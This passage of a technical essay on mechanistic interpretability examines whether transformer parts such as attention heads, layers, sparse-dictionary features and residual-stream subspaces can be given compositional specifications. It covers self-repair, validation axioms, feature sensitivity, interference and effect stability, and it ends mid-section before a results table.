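The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 directions, of which 52 pushed against the signal and 16 pushed with it. For the median direction, lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two other doses to within 9% of the direction's range. A part that stayed idle until it detected damage would instead produce a flat stretch and then a rise. The straight-line fits are therefore good evidence that many of these parts are always active, but they come mostly from one task and one answer position. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the names task also followed a line.

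*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the effects of removing ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. The backup response grew, while copy suppression weakened almost to zero. The part of the repair that comes from releasing suppression must therefore run out. In another test, researchers kept the retrieval heads in place and hid their direct output from selected backup heads only. These backups barely responded, although they did respond when the retrieval heads were removed completely. The signal apparently reaches them through other components, so a contract for a backup head can't state its assumption only in terms of what the retrieval heads write.

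### Intact and damaged networks

Whether self-repair breaks a contract depends on what the contract is about. Consider two contracts for the name movers:

- In the unmodified model, on prompts like the one about Mary, they raise the margin.
- If someone removes them, the margin falls by the amount they contributed.

Self-repair leaves the first contract standing, because it is only about the intact network. The second contract is false.

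People need the second kind of contract when they prune a model or delete a component to remove an unwanted ability. Because of self-repair, the ability may survive the deletion. Someone who wants a model to keep working after a fault would prefer a contract that guarantees a minimum amount of repair. Measurements on ordinary text offer little support for such a guarantee, because repair on a single token ranges from almost none of the loss to more than all of it.

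The line found by Ahmad and colleagues comes closest. Its assumption would be a dose between −1 and +1, and its guarantee would be an approximate formula for the later direction's contribution. But common ablations often fall outside this range. If a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart, the midpoint of 4 is a dose of 0, and each step of 1 in the neuron's value is one unit of dose. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −4, so an experimenter who means to delete the neuron is sending a "false" signal four times as strong as the false statement's own. Replacing the neuron's value with an average gives a dose near 0 across many statements, but not for every statement. A removal contract therefore has to specify the replacement value, as in the two-head example.

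Fine-tuning the model or editing another component can invalidate the intact-network contract. Ordinary prompts can too, by changing which heads are active. Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers moving names in general text with nothing removed. The claim that the backup heads write little therefore holds for the intact model on one kind of prompt, but not in general.

### Choosing a group

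A group contract needs a list of members. Measurements on the intact network may not be enough to find them, as Gong and colleagues prove with a constructed example. Two heads have the same activation, the same influence on the output for small changes, and no effect when either is removed. After the main heads are removed, only one of the two matters. No score based only on those three measurements of the intact network can tell them apart.

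Their own score compares two removals:

score of a head = effect of removing it when the main heads are gone − effect of removing it when they are present

On the names task, this score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best intact-network score. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the figure dropped to 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the score seems to find backups for the name movers specifically. Holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers reduced the margin by another 0.90, so the model was relying on their response.

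The evidence from other settings is weaker. In twelve tests on four kinds of head, the score agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, researchers used the score to choose heads to add to an incomplete set of induction heads. The added heads always beat an equal number of random heads, but beat the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five cases.

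Ranking heads by this score probably also leaves out some heads that belong in the group. A head whose effect shrinks after the removal gets a negative score. The two copy-suppression heads should behave like this, since they have less to suppress. If so, a group chosen by the score would leave out the heads responsible for 39% of the repair. A group limited to heads that do the same job would leave them out too, because they work against the name movers.

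Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation for such groups. A model may have many heads that can do the same task, and the first one does it and marks it as done for the others. That would suggest a group contract that if the residual stream marks a task as unfinished, some later head will do it. As evidence, they fed the backups the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to move names. But they noticed that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so this kind of contract might not be available for some of the most basic heads.

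Which heads belong to a group also depends on the prompt, though more on its task than on its wording. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that some heads are active whether a prompt teaches a task by example or by instruction, and that they write the same thing in both cases. Unrelated tasks often use different heads. *K-MSHC* (2025) reaches a similar result for grammar and arithmetic. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B share only three attention heads. A group contract should therefore name the task in its assumption, and a head will often belong to several groups.

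The neurons involved in self-repair change even more. Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Pythia-160M and listed the ten last-layer neurons that repaired the most on each token. No neuron was listed for more than 16% of the tokens, so a fixed group of neurons would have missed much of the repair.

Grouping heads by how they communicate avoids having to choose a task, but the groups can be very large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) places the induction heads of Pythia-2.8B in a community of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Researchers would normally test such a group by comparing the effect of removing it with the effect of removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. Those layers didn't have enough other heads, so the comparison set had to include 222 members of the community, and removing that set destroyed 90.5% of the effect under test.

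### What a group contract gives up

Each head can write to at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so the three name movers and eight backups can together write to as many as 704. Adding the two copy-suppression heads raises the limit to 832, which is more than the stream has. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole group leaves any part of the stream unchanged, although it gives each head this weak frame condition.

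The sum is also incomplete until the last member has run. The name movers come in earlier layers than the backups, so a component between them receives only part of the group's output. Removing the name movers can change that part a great deal even when the final sum hardly changes. A contract about the final sum therefore helps predict the answer but not the behavior of the components in between.

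Pooling also makes the guarantee vaguer. "These thirteen heads keep the right name ahead" doesn't specify where any of them attend or what else they write. It may not hold for every prompt either, since the steady margin of 2.29 is an average and repair varies between cases. Pooling helps if one wants a contract about the answer to one kind of question, but the resulting contract is of little use for building contracts about other parts.

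### Layers as blocks

Taking a whole layer as the unit avoids having to choose which heads to group, but it doesn't remove redundancy. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a study of how models cope with corrupted input, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP blocks on number sequences. Removing four, six or all eight heads of one layer left accuracy close to normal, averaged over the layers. They also cite a 2024 finding by Lad and others that models keep 72% to 95% of their predictions when middle layers are deleted or swapped. A specification of how much the answer depends on a layer is therefore no safer than the same specification for a head.

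The advantage of a layer is its clean boundary. If a layer's output is defined as the whole residual stream after it, at every position, then the next layer receives only this output, and no other component can bypass it. The model becomes a chain of layers, and each layer's guarantee only has to satisfy the next layer's assumption.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, provide a way to check descriptions of such a chain. They divide a network into consecutive components, and write a readable program with one step for each component. The network works with vectors and the program works with symbols, so they need two translations:

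- The abstraction map α turns the network's vectors into symbols, such as "the third clause is x₁ or not x₄".
- The concretization map γ turns symbols back into vectors, for example by using a typical vector for that clause.

Let x be an input, t(x) the network's answer and sᵢ the network's actual state after component i. Let hᵢ be step i of the program, Hᵢ its first i steps run in sequence, and Tᵢ the part of the network after component i. For every component, four equations must each hold on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs:

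| Axiom | Equation |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(sᵢ) = Hᵢ(α₀(x)) |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(sᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix replaceability | Tᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(α₀(x)))) = t(x) |
| Component replaceability | Tᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁)))) = t(x) |

The test for component equivalence translates a block's real input into symbols, runs one step of the program, and compares the result with the block's real output. The test for prefix equivalence makes the same comparison after running the program from the beginning, so mistakes in earlier steps carry over. The tests for the replaceability axioms insert the program's result into the real network, run the remaining components, and check whether the final answer changes.

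Component equivalence is very close to a contract. The assumption is that the incoming state translates to certain symbols, and the guarantee is that the outgoing state translates to the symbols the program predicts. The guarantee may fail on a share ε of inputs, and researchers estimate ε by sampling from a chosen distribution. The guarantee does not cover inputs from outside that distribution.

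Self-repair might make the replaceability axioms too easy to satisfy. If later layers can compensate for a removed layer, they may also compensate for a wrong description of it, and the error would then not show in the final answer. The equivalence axioms don't have this weakness, because they compare the states directly. Palumbo and colleagues describe a related problem with components that run side by side. If two of them do redundant work and the program is wrong about both, replacing one at a time may not reveal the error, because the other still supplies the right information. Merging the two removes the problem but prevents checking them separately. Another option is to test every combination of replacements, but thirteen heads have 8,192 combinations.

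### Two small networks

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", with up to five variables (this is a small case of a problem called 2-SAT). The network was right 99.76% of the time. Their program for it has three steps:

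1. The first layer reads the formula and stores each clause at the position of the clause's second variable.
2. In the second layer, 34 neurons test particular assignments, and each becomes active when its condition holds.
3. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

These are the failure rates when short decision trees describe the 34 neurons. Each is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

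| Axiom | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | under 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | under 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The first step had no mismatches in the test set when Palumbo and colleagues ignored the order of the two variables in a clause, but its failure rate was 84.9% when order counted. Ignoring order is reasonable here, since it doesn't affect whether a formula is satisfiable and the second layer hardly responds to it. Still, one choice in the abstraction map can change a block's description from almost always true to mostly false.

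The decision trees predicted which neurons were active better than a simpler description did, failing on 18.2% of formulas rather than 30.9%. But inserting the simpler description into the network changed the answer on only 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees. The trees are therefore the better choice if the contract is meant to cover the block's state, and the simpler description is better if it is meant to cover the answer.

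The second and third steps also match less closely than the table suggests. The abstraction map counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but the concretization map sets active neurons to 2. When the researchers used 0.5 in both maps, inserting the decision trees changed the answer on 24.9% of formulas. "Above 0.5" summarizes the neurons fairly accurately, but it is too weak a guarantee for the next step. In the real network, several moderately active neurons may together do what the program assigns to one.

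The second case was a one-layer network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and others worked out in 2023 that it represents the numbers as sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches with this account in their test set, which puts the failure rate below 0.034%, but they treated two middle states as equal whenever both had the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead rounded the middle values to one decimal place, the description failed on every input. The account thus predicts the network's answers, but it defines a correct middle step partly by the later results. It falls a little short as a contract, because a contract should let engineers use one part without looking at the later ones.

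### How errors add up

Suppose each block in a chain fails to match its description on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The program is correct after n blocks if all n matched their descriptions, so it is wrong on at most nε of inputs. This is the union bound, which holds even if the blocks fail on entirely different inputs.

By the union bound, a chain of 24 blocks that each fail on 2% of inputs could fail on up to 48% of inputs. At 50 blocks the bound reaches 100% and gives no guarantee. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98ⁿ for n blocks, which is about 38% for 24 blocks and 64% for 50. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% for the chain of 24 with this bound, each block could fail on at most one input in 2,400.

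These figures apply to component equivalence. For component replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive such a bound only under much stronger conditions, including that every component of the network is invertible. Without these conditions, replacing many blocks together could ruin the answer even if each block is safe to replace alone.

They also tested a description with a known error. In the first step of the 2-SAT program, they replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time, which corrupted nearly a tenth of formulas because each formula has ten clauses. In the component check, failures rose to 9.4% for the first step but did not change for the later steps, including the last, which stayed at 0.4%. In the prefix check, the failure rate for the whole program rose from 1.3% to 3.2% of formulas. Judging the program by the last step's component score alone would have underestimated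 its failure rate by a factor of seven.

Adding up the component scores overestimates the whole chain's error instead. After the injected error, they sum to 28%, nearly nine times the actual 3.2%. The last step only checks whether any neuron is active, so a mistake about one neuron often makes no difference when another is active. The 2-SAT program is therefore more accurate than the component scores suggest, but finding this out requires running the whole chain, which contracts were supposed to make unnecessary.

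Using fewer, larger blocks reduces the sum of their failure rates. If each block fails on 2% of inputs, dividing 24 layers into four stages of six gives a bound of 8%, compared with 48% when each layer is its own block. But each stage's description has to cover six layers while staying short and just as accurate. A single contract for the entire network leaves no errors to add up, but it doesn't describe the parts.

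Translating between vectors and symbols is a further obstacle for language models. In the 2-SAT network, the first abstraction map only had to compare each stored vector with the vectors of 100 possible clauses. A map for a layer of a language model would need symbols for everything that later layers might use, and nobody can list those things without first finding out how the residual stream represents them.

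## Features found by sparse dictionaries

The usual way to find such symbols is with a sparse dictionary, such as the autoencoders Kissane and colleagues trained on the output of attention layers. If each feature in a dictionary stands for one property, a feature's contract could be much shorter than one for a head or a layer.

### How a dictionary defines a feature

The two main kinds of dictionary are sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that the two have the same structure. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, an offset bᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ. Given a vector x, the dictionary computes

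zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

output = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant vector

The number zᵢ is the feature's activation. An SAE learns to make the output match x itself. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP block and learns to match the block's output. In both cases, training minimises

‖target − output‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The last term penalises activity, so only a few features are active on each token. A larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate dictionary.

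An SAE feature describes part of the model's state at one place. A transcoder feature is more like a component, because it reads from the residual stream before an MLP block and writes to the stream after it. But neither is part of the model in the way that an attention head is, and both can be rough approximations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Their largest dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. They warn that even a dictionary with no error on its training text could compute its output differently from the model, and then fail on unfamiliar text. A feature's contract therefore holds exactly only for the model with the dictionary swapped in, and must allow for error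 when applied to the original.

The contract has three clauses:

- Activation: the feature is on when the text has a stated property, and off otherwise.
- Output: when the feature is on, it writes zᵢdᵢ.
- Effect: this output changes later features, or the model's answer, in a stated way.

The output clause is true by definition. The other two have to be tested against the model's behaviour.

### When a feature is on

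A feature is on when eᵢ · x + bᵢ is above zero. This rule is exact, but it refers to an activation vector, and a useful contract would refer to the text, as in "on for harmful requests". Researchers usually write such a description after reading the texts that activate the feature most. These texts can be evidence that the feature is on only for harmful requests, but not that it is on for all of them.

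Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on relevant text. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets that activated it and asked a language model to write ten similar ones, without describing the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Among the features they tested in a Gemma-2-2B sparse autoencoder with about a million features, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. Of these, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

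The misses don't seem to happen because the language model wrote poor imitations. Annotators who did not know where each text came from looked at 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples.

About 94% of the interpretable features responded to more than half of the similar texts, which is encouraging support for a label but weak support for a specification. Ten texts is also a small sample, since a feature that misses one similar text in ten still has a 35% chance of responding to all ten.

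Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These averages exclude rare features and features that stopped responding when the researchers cut the text down to about ten tokens on either side. These filters removed 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest ones, so we know little about the sensitivity of most features in a large dictionary.

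One cause of misses is feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra. Training penalizes activating both on the same text more than activating one, so it can leave the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. A contract for the mathematics feature could assume that the algebra feature is off, but someone would have to find every such exception, and the contract would then depend on the dictionary's other features.

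Some activation clauses can be read off the weights. To find candidate tokens for each transcoder feature, *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) compared the feature's encoder vector with all token embeddings and added tokens associated with strongly connected earlier features. It then ran the model on each candidate and kept those that activated the feature. This produced descriptions for 58.8% of the features examined in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. "On for these tokens" is probably a fairly stable clause for many of these features, but each token was tested by itself, and a feature may also respond to things that aren't on its list. Most of the other features depend on context, and descriptions based on example texts tend to be poor for them too.

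The activation clause can be exact in a small domain. Ameisen and colleagues recorded where Haiku's features are active on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that one feature represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, though from example texts alone they had taken it to mean "the sum ends in 5". Because every sum was tested, the feature's contract for these sums can list the cases where it is active.

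Addition also shows that some activation clauses are impossible. Let f(a, b) be the value of eᵢ · x + bᵢ on the sum a + b, and suppose each number contributes to it separately. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the feature is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no feature that reads the two numbers directly can be on exactly when the sum is 5. The model needs an intermediate step, and Ameisen and colleagues found features that provide it, including the feature for 6 and 9.

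### One model, many dictionaries

The list of a model's features depends on the dictionary, unlike the list of its heads. Leask and others argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find a canonical list of units, one that everyone would arrive at.

Larger dictionaries often split a feature into several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the dictionary grew.

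The training method also affects which features an SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared three SAEs of the same size, trained with different methods on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. In a rule-following task, 78 features in one SAE were active on nearly all prompts, compared with 22 in another and 20 in the third.

A contract written for one dictionary's features can still be true, just as a function can satisfy its contract even though programmers could have divided the program differently. But whoever retrains the dictionary has to write new contracts even though the model is the same, and contracts from different dictionaries may not compose. The choice of dictionary can even change the apparent mechanism. A LessWrong post on unfaithful cross-layer transcoders gives preliminary evidence that they sometimes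 imply very different circuits than single-layer transcoders do for the same behaviour.

### Fixed connections between features

Transcoders have a real advantage when we ask how one feature affects another. Suppose feature i in an earlier layer writes zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and feature j in a later layer reads the stream. Because the stream is a sum, we can separate feature i's part from the rest:

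eⱼ · x + bⱼ = zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) + eⱼ · (everything else) + bⱼ

Feature i therefore contributes zᵢVᵢⱼ to feature j's input, where

Vᵢⱼ = dᵢ · eⱼ

The activation zᵢ depends on the prompt, but Vᵢⱼ depends only on the transcoders' weights. If Vᵢⱼ is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to feature j's input, whatever the text is about. (For a cross-layer transcoder, dᵢ is the sum of the feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between.)

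SAEs do not provide a fixed number for how strongly a feature before an MLP block affects one after it, because the signal passes through the block's neurons, whose response depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder replaces the block, so the transcoder's features take the place of those neurons.

Dunefsky and colleagues picked a feature in GPT-2 Small at random and tried to work out what it does using only its connections and the activations of other features, without reading any text that activates it. They guessed that it responds to semicolons between citations, as in "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". They then read the texts that activate it and found that the guess was right.

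The statement "feature i adds zᵢVᵢⱼ to feature j's input" is short and holds for every prompt, and anyone can compute zᵢVᵢⱼ. But it covers only the direct path at one token position. Feature i can also affect feature j through intermediate features, or through attention heads that carry its output to another position. A contribution that passes through a head is multiplied by an attention weight, which depends on the prompt.

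Like Dunefsky and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues take these attention weights as given, which sometimes leaves out the most important step. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", their method traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

Many models also rescale the residual stream before passing it to an MLP block, much as they do before computing the logits. Golimblevskaia and colleagues include this rescaling in their formula but treat the scaling factor as a constant for each input. A contract for all inputs would need to include a range for that factor.

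### Interference

Whether feature j switches on depends on everything in the residual stream, so it can't be predicted from feature i's contribution alone. In a model with millions of features and a few thousand dimensions, nearly every pair of features has a nonzero connection, even when the features are unrelated.

Suppose feature i adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to feature j's input. Another 300 features are active, each with an activation of 4 and a connection of +0.02 or −0.02 to feature j, so each adds or subtracts 0.08. (A dot product of about 0.02 is typical for two random directions in 2,500 dimensions.) If the signs are independent, the sum of these contributions has a standard deviation of

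0.08 × √300 ≈ 1.4

The typical interference is not much smaller than the signal. If feature j switches on when its input exceeds 1, interference alone would switch it on about 24% of the time. Interference would also keep feature j off about 24% of the time when feature i is active. In the worst case, 300 contributions have the same sign and add up to 24. A contract that guarantees "feature j is on when feature i is on" therefore has to assume some limit on the interference.

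Real models may be less noisy than this example. Ameisen and colleagues counted an average of 88 active features per token in a small 18-layer model and 235 in Haiku. With 88 active features instead of 300, the standard deviation in the example falls to 0.75. Training also tends to reduce interference that causes mistakes, but only on text like the training data.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, discuss several ways to define interference weights. One is to compare the observed connections with those the model would have if it didn't need to compress its features. Another is to remove a connection and see whether the loss increases. In one of their small networks, useful connections and interference overlapped in size, so ignoring all the small connections would not have separated the two.

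*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example of an interference weight in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection changed the model's prediction, it made the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues also tried removing the connections that had the least effect on the model's output. Removing 70% of all connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the model has about 331 million connections, so the remaining 15% would still be about 50 million. A list of contracts for those would be far longer than the 2.9 million weights it was supposed to summarise. They suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better way of filtering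 connections.

### Correcting with co-activation

Another way to filter connections is to check which features are active together. If two features never are, the connection between them has no effect on the texts examined, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each connection by a statistic from a sample of text:

corrected connection = Vᵢⱼ × average(zᵢzⱼ) / average(zⱼ)

The fraction is feature i's average activation, with more weight given to tokens on which feature j is strongly active. Suppose two features both connect to feature j:

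| | Connection Vᵢⱼ | Weighted average activation | Corrected connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Feature B | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |

Feature A has the larger connection but is hardly ever active alongside feature j, so the correction ranks feature B twenty times higher.

When Ameisen and colleagues applied this correction to a feature that makes the model say the name of a game, many more of its top connections made sense. But many extremely small connections also got high scores, so the correction did more than remove interference. It also handles inhibition badly. If feature i always keeps feature j off, the two are never active together, so the corrected connection is zero and the contract would omit the inhibition.

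The correction also makes the result depend on a dataset again, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out. For example, a connection that matters only in legal agreements will score close to zero on a sample of web pages. Unlike the original Vᵢⱼ, which is the same for all text, the corrected value summarises behaviour on one collection of texts, so a contract that uses it should name that collection in its assumption.

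Restricting the domain sometimes makes the correction unnecessary. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, they could interpret most of the raw connections. For example, the feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. A contract for these connections would apply only to addition, but it could use the fixed weights directly.

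### What a feature does to the answer

To steer a model by strengthening or removing a feature, an engineer needs the effect clause to be stable. Hoang and colleagues tested this stability with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), which removes the same feature in many contexts and compares the results. They applied it to three SAEs for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B: a standard ReLU SAE, which uses the formula above; a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations; and a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of several sizes.

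For each prompt on which a feature was active, they replaced the model's activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers. Then they did the same with the feature's activation set to zero. The SAE's reconstruction error is present in both runs, so it doesn't distort the comparison. The feature's effect in that context is

Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

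Removing a feature always changes the layer-12 vector along the same line, dᵢ, and only the size of the change varies. If Δ points in different directions in different contexts, the later layers must cause the difference.

Hoang and colleagues compared directions by scaling every Δ to length 1 and averaging the dot products over all pairs of contexts. An average of 1 means that the feature pushes the logits in the same direction in every context, and they required at least 0.8 to call a feature's direction stable. For the other features, they looked for looser patterns, such as effects that lie along one line but with both signs, or that stay within a few dimensions.

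They expected the answer to depend on which of two roles a feature plays. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying a word, on whatever the prompt supplies.

The search for pointer-like features used prompts for four tasks: copying from a random sequence of words, matching words to arbitrary labels, applying rules about invented categories ("Every storpist is a stopin"), and translating words. Translation also needs knowledge that isn't in the prompt, so it was treated as a mixture of the two roles. The selected features were active on at least 90% of the prompts for a task, and on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of that task's prompt families.

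This gave 239 features across the four tasks and three SAEs, counting a feature once for each task in which it appeared. Only three had one stable direction, and three more had effects that stayed within a few dimensions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of the categories.

Removing nine of the selected features from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on the label-matching task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. A set of features can therefore be crucial to a task even when hardly any of them push the logits in a consistent direction.

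For value-like features, Hoang and colleagues used an automated search for features that control which country the model names for a city. Their results were more varied:

| | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Excluded for too little evidence | 5,185 | 1,661 | 1,904 |
| Eligible features | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Low-dimensional effects | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
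| One stable direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Other structured patterns | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse effects | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No category | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

Stable single directions are rare here too, occurring in at most 1.2% of the eligible features in any SAE. Low-dimensional effects are much more common here than among the pointer-like features, but the guarantee they provide is weak because some have as many as eight dimensions. Knowing that an effect lies in a particular eight-dimensional subspace rules out most ways of changing Gemma's 256,000 logits, but it doesn't determine whether the logit for "France" goes up or down.

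The percentages leave out features with fewer than eight usable effects. Features with low-dimensional effects make up only 8% to 15% of all selected features. Many eligible features, including most in the ReLU SAE, fitted no category. These unclassified features are not evidence of diffuse effects, because the method found no clear support for that pattern either.

It is also hard to tell how much of the difference between the two groups comes from their roles, because the researchers selected the groups by different procedures and the copying tasks change the right answer from prompt to prompt by design. They kept at most 64 contexts per feature and studied one layer of one fairly small model. A feature with a stable direction in 64 prompts about cities might behave differently in a story or in code.

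FEGA's categories also cover only one kind of stability, that of the directions of a feature's effects. FEGA reports variation in size separately, so even the few features with one stable direction may act strongly in one context and weakly in another. A feature with no stable direction could still satisfy a contract about the right answer if it always raised that answer's logit by about the same amount, even while its effects on thousands of other tokens varied.

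### Writing a contract for an operation

A pointer-like feature could have a stable contract if the contract describes an operation instead of a fixed output. For example, programmers routinely specify that a swap function exchanges two entries, and that contract is stable even though the function writes different numbers on different calls.

Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 when the prompt asks for a copy of "apple", and does the same to the logit of "car" when the prompt asks for a copy of "car". If no other logits change, the two effects on the logit vector are orthogonal. But the same guarantee holds in both cases: the feature adds 2 to the logit of the word to be copied.

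Researchers could test such a contract by identifying the word to be copied in each prompt and measuring the feature's effect on that word's logit. Hoang and colleagues suggest that pointer-like effects look diffuse because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. Their results fit this explanation, but they would also fit features whose effects follow no rule. This test could distinguish between the two.

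Even if the test succeeded, the feature could not satisfy the contract by itself. It writes zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is fixed, so only the number zᵢ can vary. That number can indicate whether the model should copy something and how strongly, but it is hard to see how it could also specify which of 256,000 words to copy. Some other component, most likely an attention head, has to supply the word.

The contract would then have to be divided between the feature and the head. The feature's part would guarantee that its activation exceeds some level on copying prompts. The head's part would assume this signal and guarantee that the head copies the word it attends to. The feature's part could be quite stable, because it specifies only when the feature is on. The head's part would have the usual problems with specifying where a head attends and how strongly it acts.

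"On for copying prompts" may also misdescribe the signal. In the TopK SAE, four of the five features that Hoang and colleagues selected for copying were also among the nine they selected for label matching. They required a feature to be active on nearly all the prompts for a task, but did not require it to be inactive on other text. Some of the features might therefore respond to something much broader, such as any prompt that contains worked examples.

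A specification for the copied word itself needs a unit that can represent many different words, and a model would normally use a set of directions for that.

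## Subspaces and components of the weights

A subspace, which is a set of directions taken together, can act like a variable in a program, with the features inside it as the variable's possible values. For example, a model could reserve one subspace for the previous word, which can only have one value at a time, and use a different direction in it for each word. The contract would resemble a type declaration, such as "these 64 dimensions hold the previous token". It would stay the same across prompts while the value changes, and it wouldn't need to mention any heads.

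If such subspaces were orthogonal, they would also provide a proper frame condition, because a component that writes only within one of them would leave the others unchanged.

### Splitting the residual stream

Researchers usually guess a variable first and then look for its subspace. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they write down a causal model of the task and train a subspace so that patching it changes the network's output as the causal model predicts. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) split the whole residual stream into subspaces without naming any variables in advance.

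The experiment started from a small network like the ones Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. The network had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. After training, features from different groups were at right angles, while features from the same group overlapped. The overlap makes sense because features that are never active together can't interfere with each other. But when each group was inactive 75% of the time, the two groups overlapped slightly. Variables that a language model rarely uses might therefore not get clean subspaces of their own.

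Their method for finding the groups is called neighbour distance minimisation (NDM):

1. Collect many residual-stream vectors h from one layer and rotate them, ĥ = Rh, where R is an orthogonal matrix.
2. Cut the coordinates of ĥ into blocks of equal size, 32 in the case of GPT-2 Small.
3. Within each block, find every vector's nearest neighbour, and train R to reduce the average distance.
4. From time to time, measure how much information pairs of blocks share. Merge two blocks if they share more than a set threshold, and continue until no pair does.

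Suppose one variable has three values, represented by three directions in the xy-plane, and another varies along z. Each vector is the sum of one value from each variable. Projected onto the xy-plane, the vectors lie on three lines, so most have a close neighbour. Projected onto the xz-plane, they mix both variables and spread out, so their neighbours are further away. Minimising the distance between neighbours therefore favours the correct split. Loosely speaking, it also reduces the entropy of each block, and because a rotation can't change the entropy of the whole space, the blocks share less information.

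### Tests in language models

Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had shown what information is present at certain points. In the task with Mary and John, for example, after layer 4 the activation at the token following "John" encodes the previous token's identity. The researchers patched in activations from a prompt with different information, one subspace at a time. If one subspace is the variable, patching it should account for nearly all of the effect.

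They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace has the entire effect. They considered anything above 0.6 satisfactory. These are averages over five tests, with and without corrections for the subspaces' size and variance:

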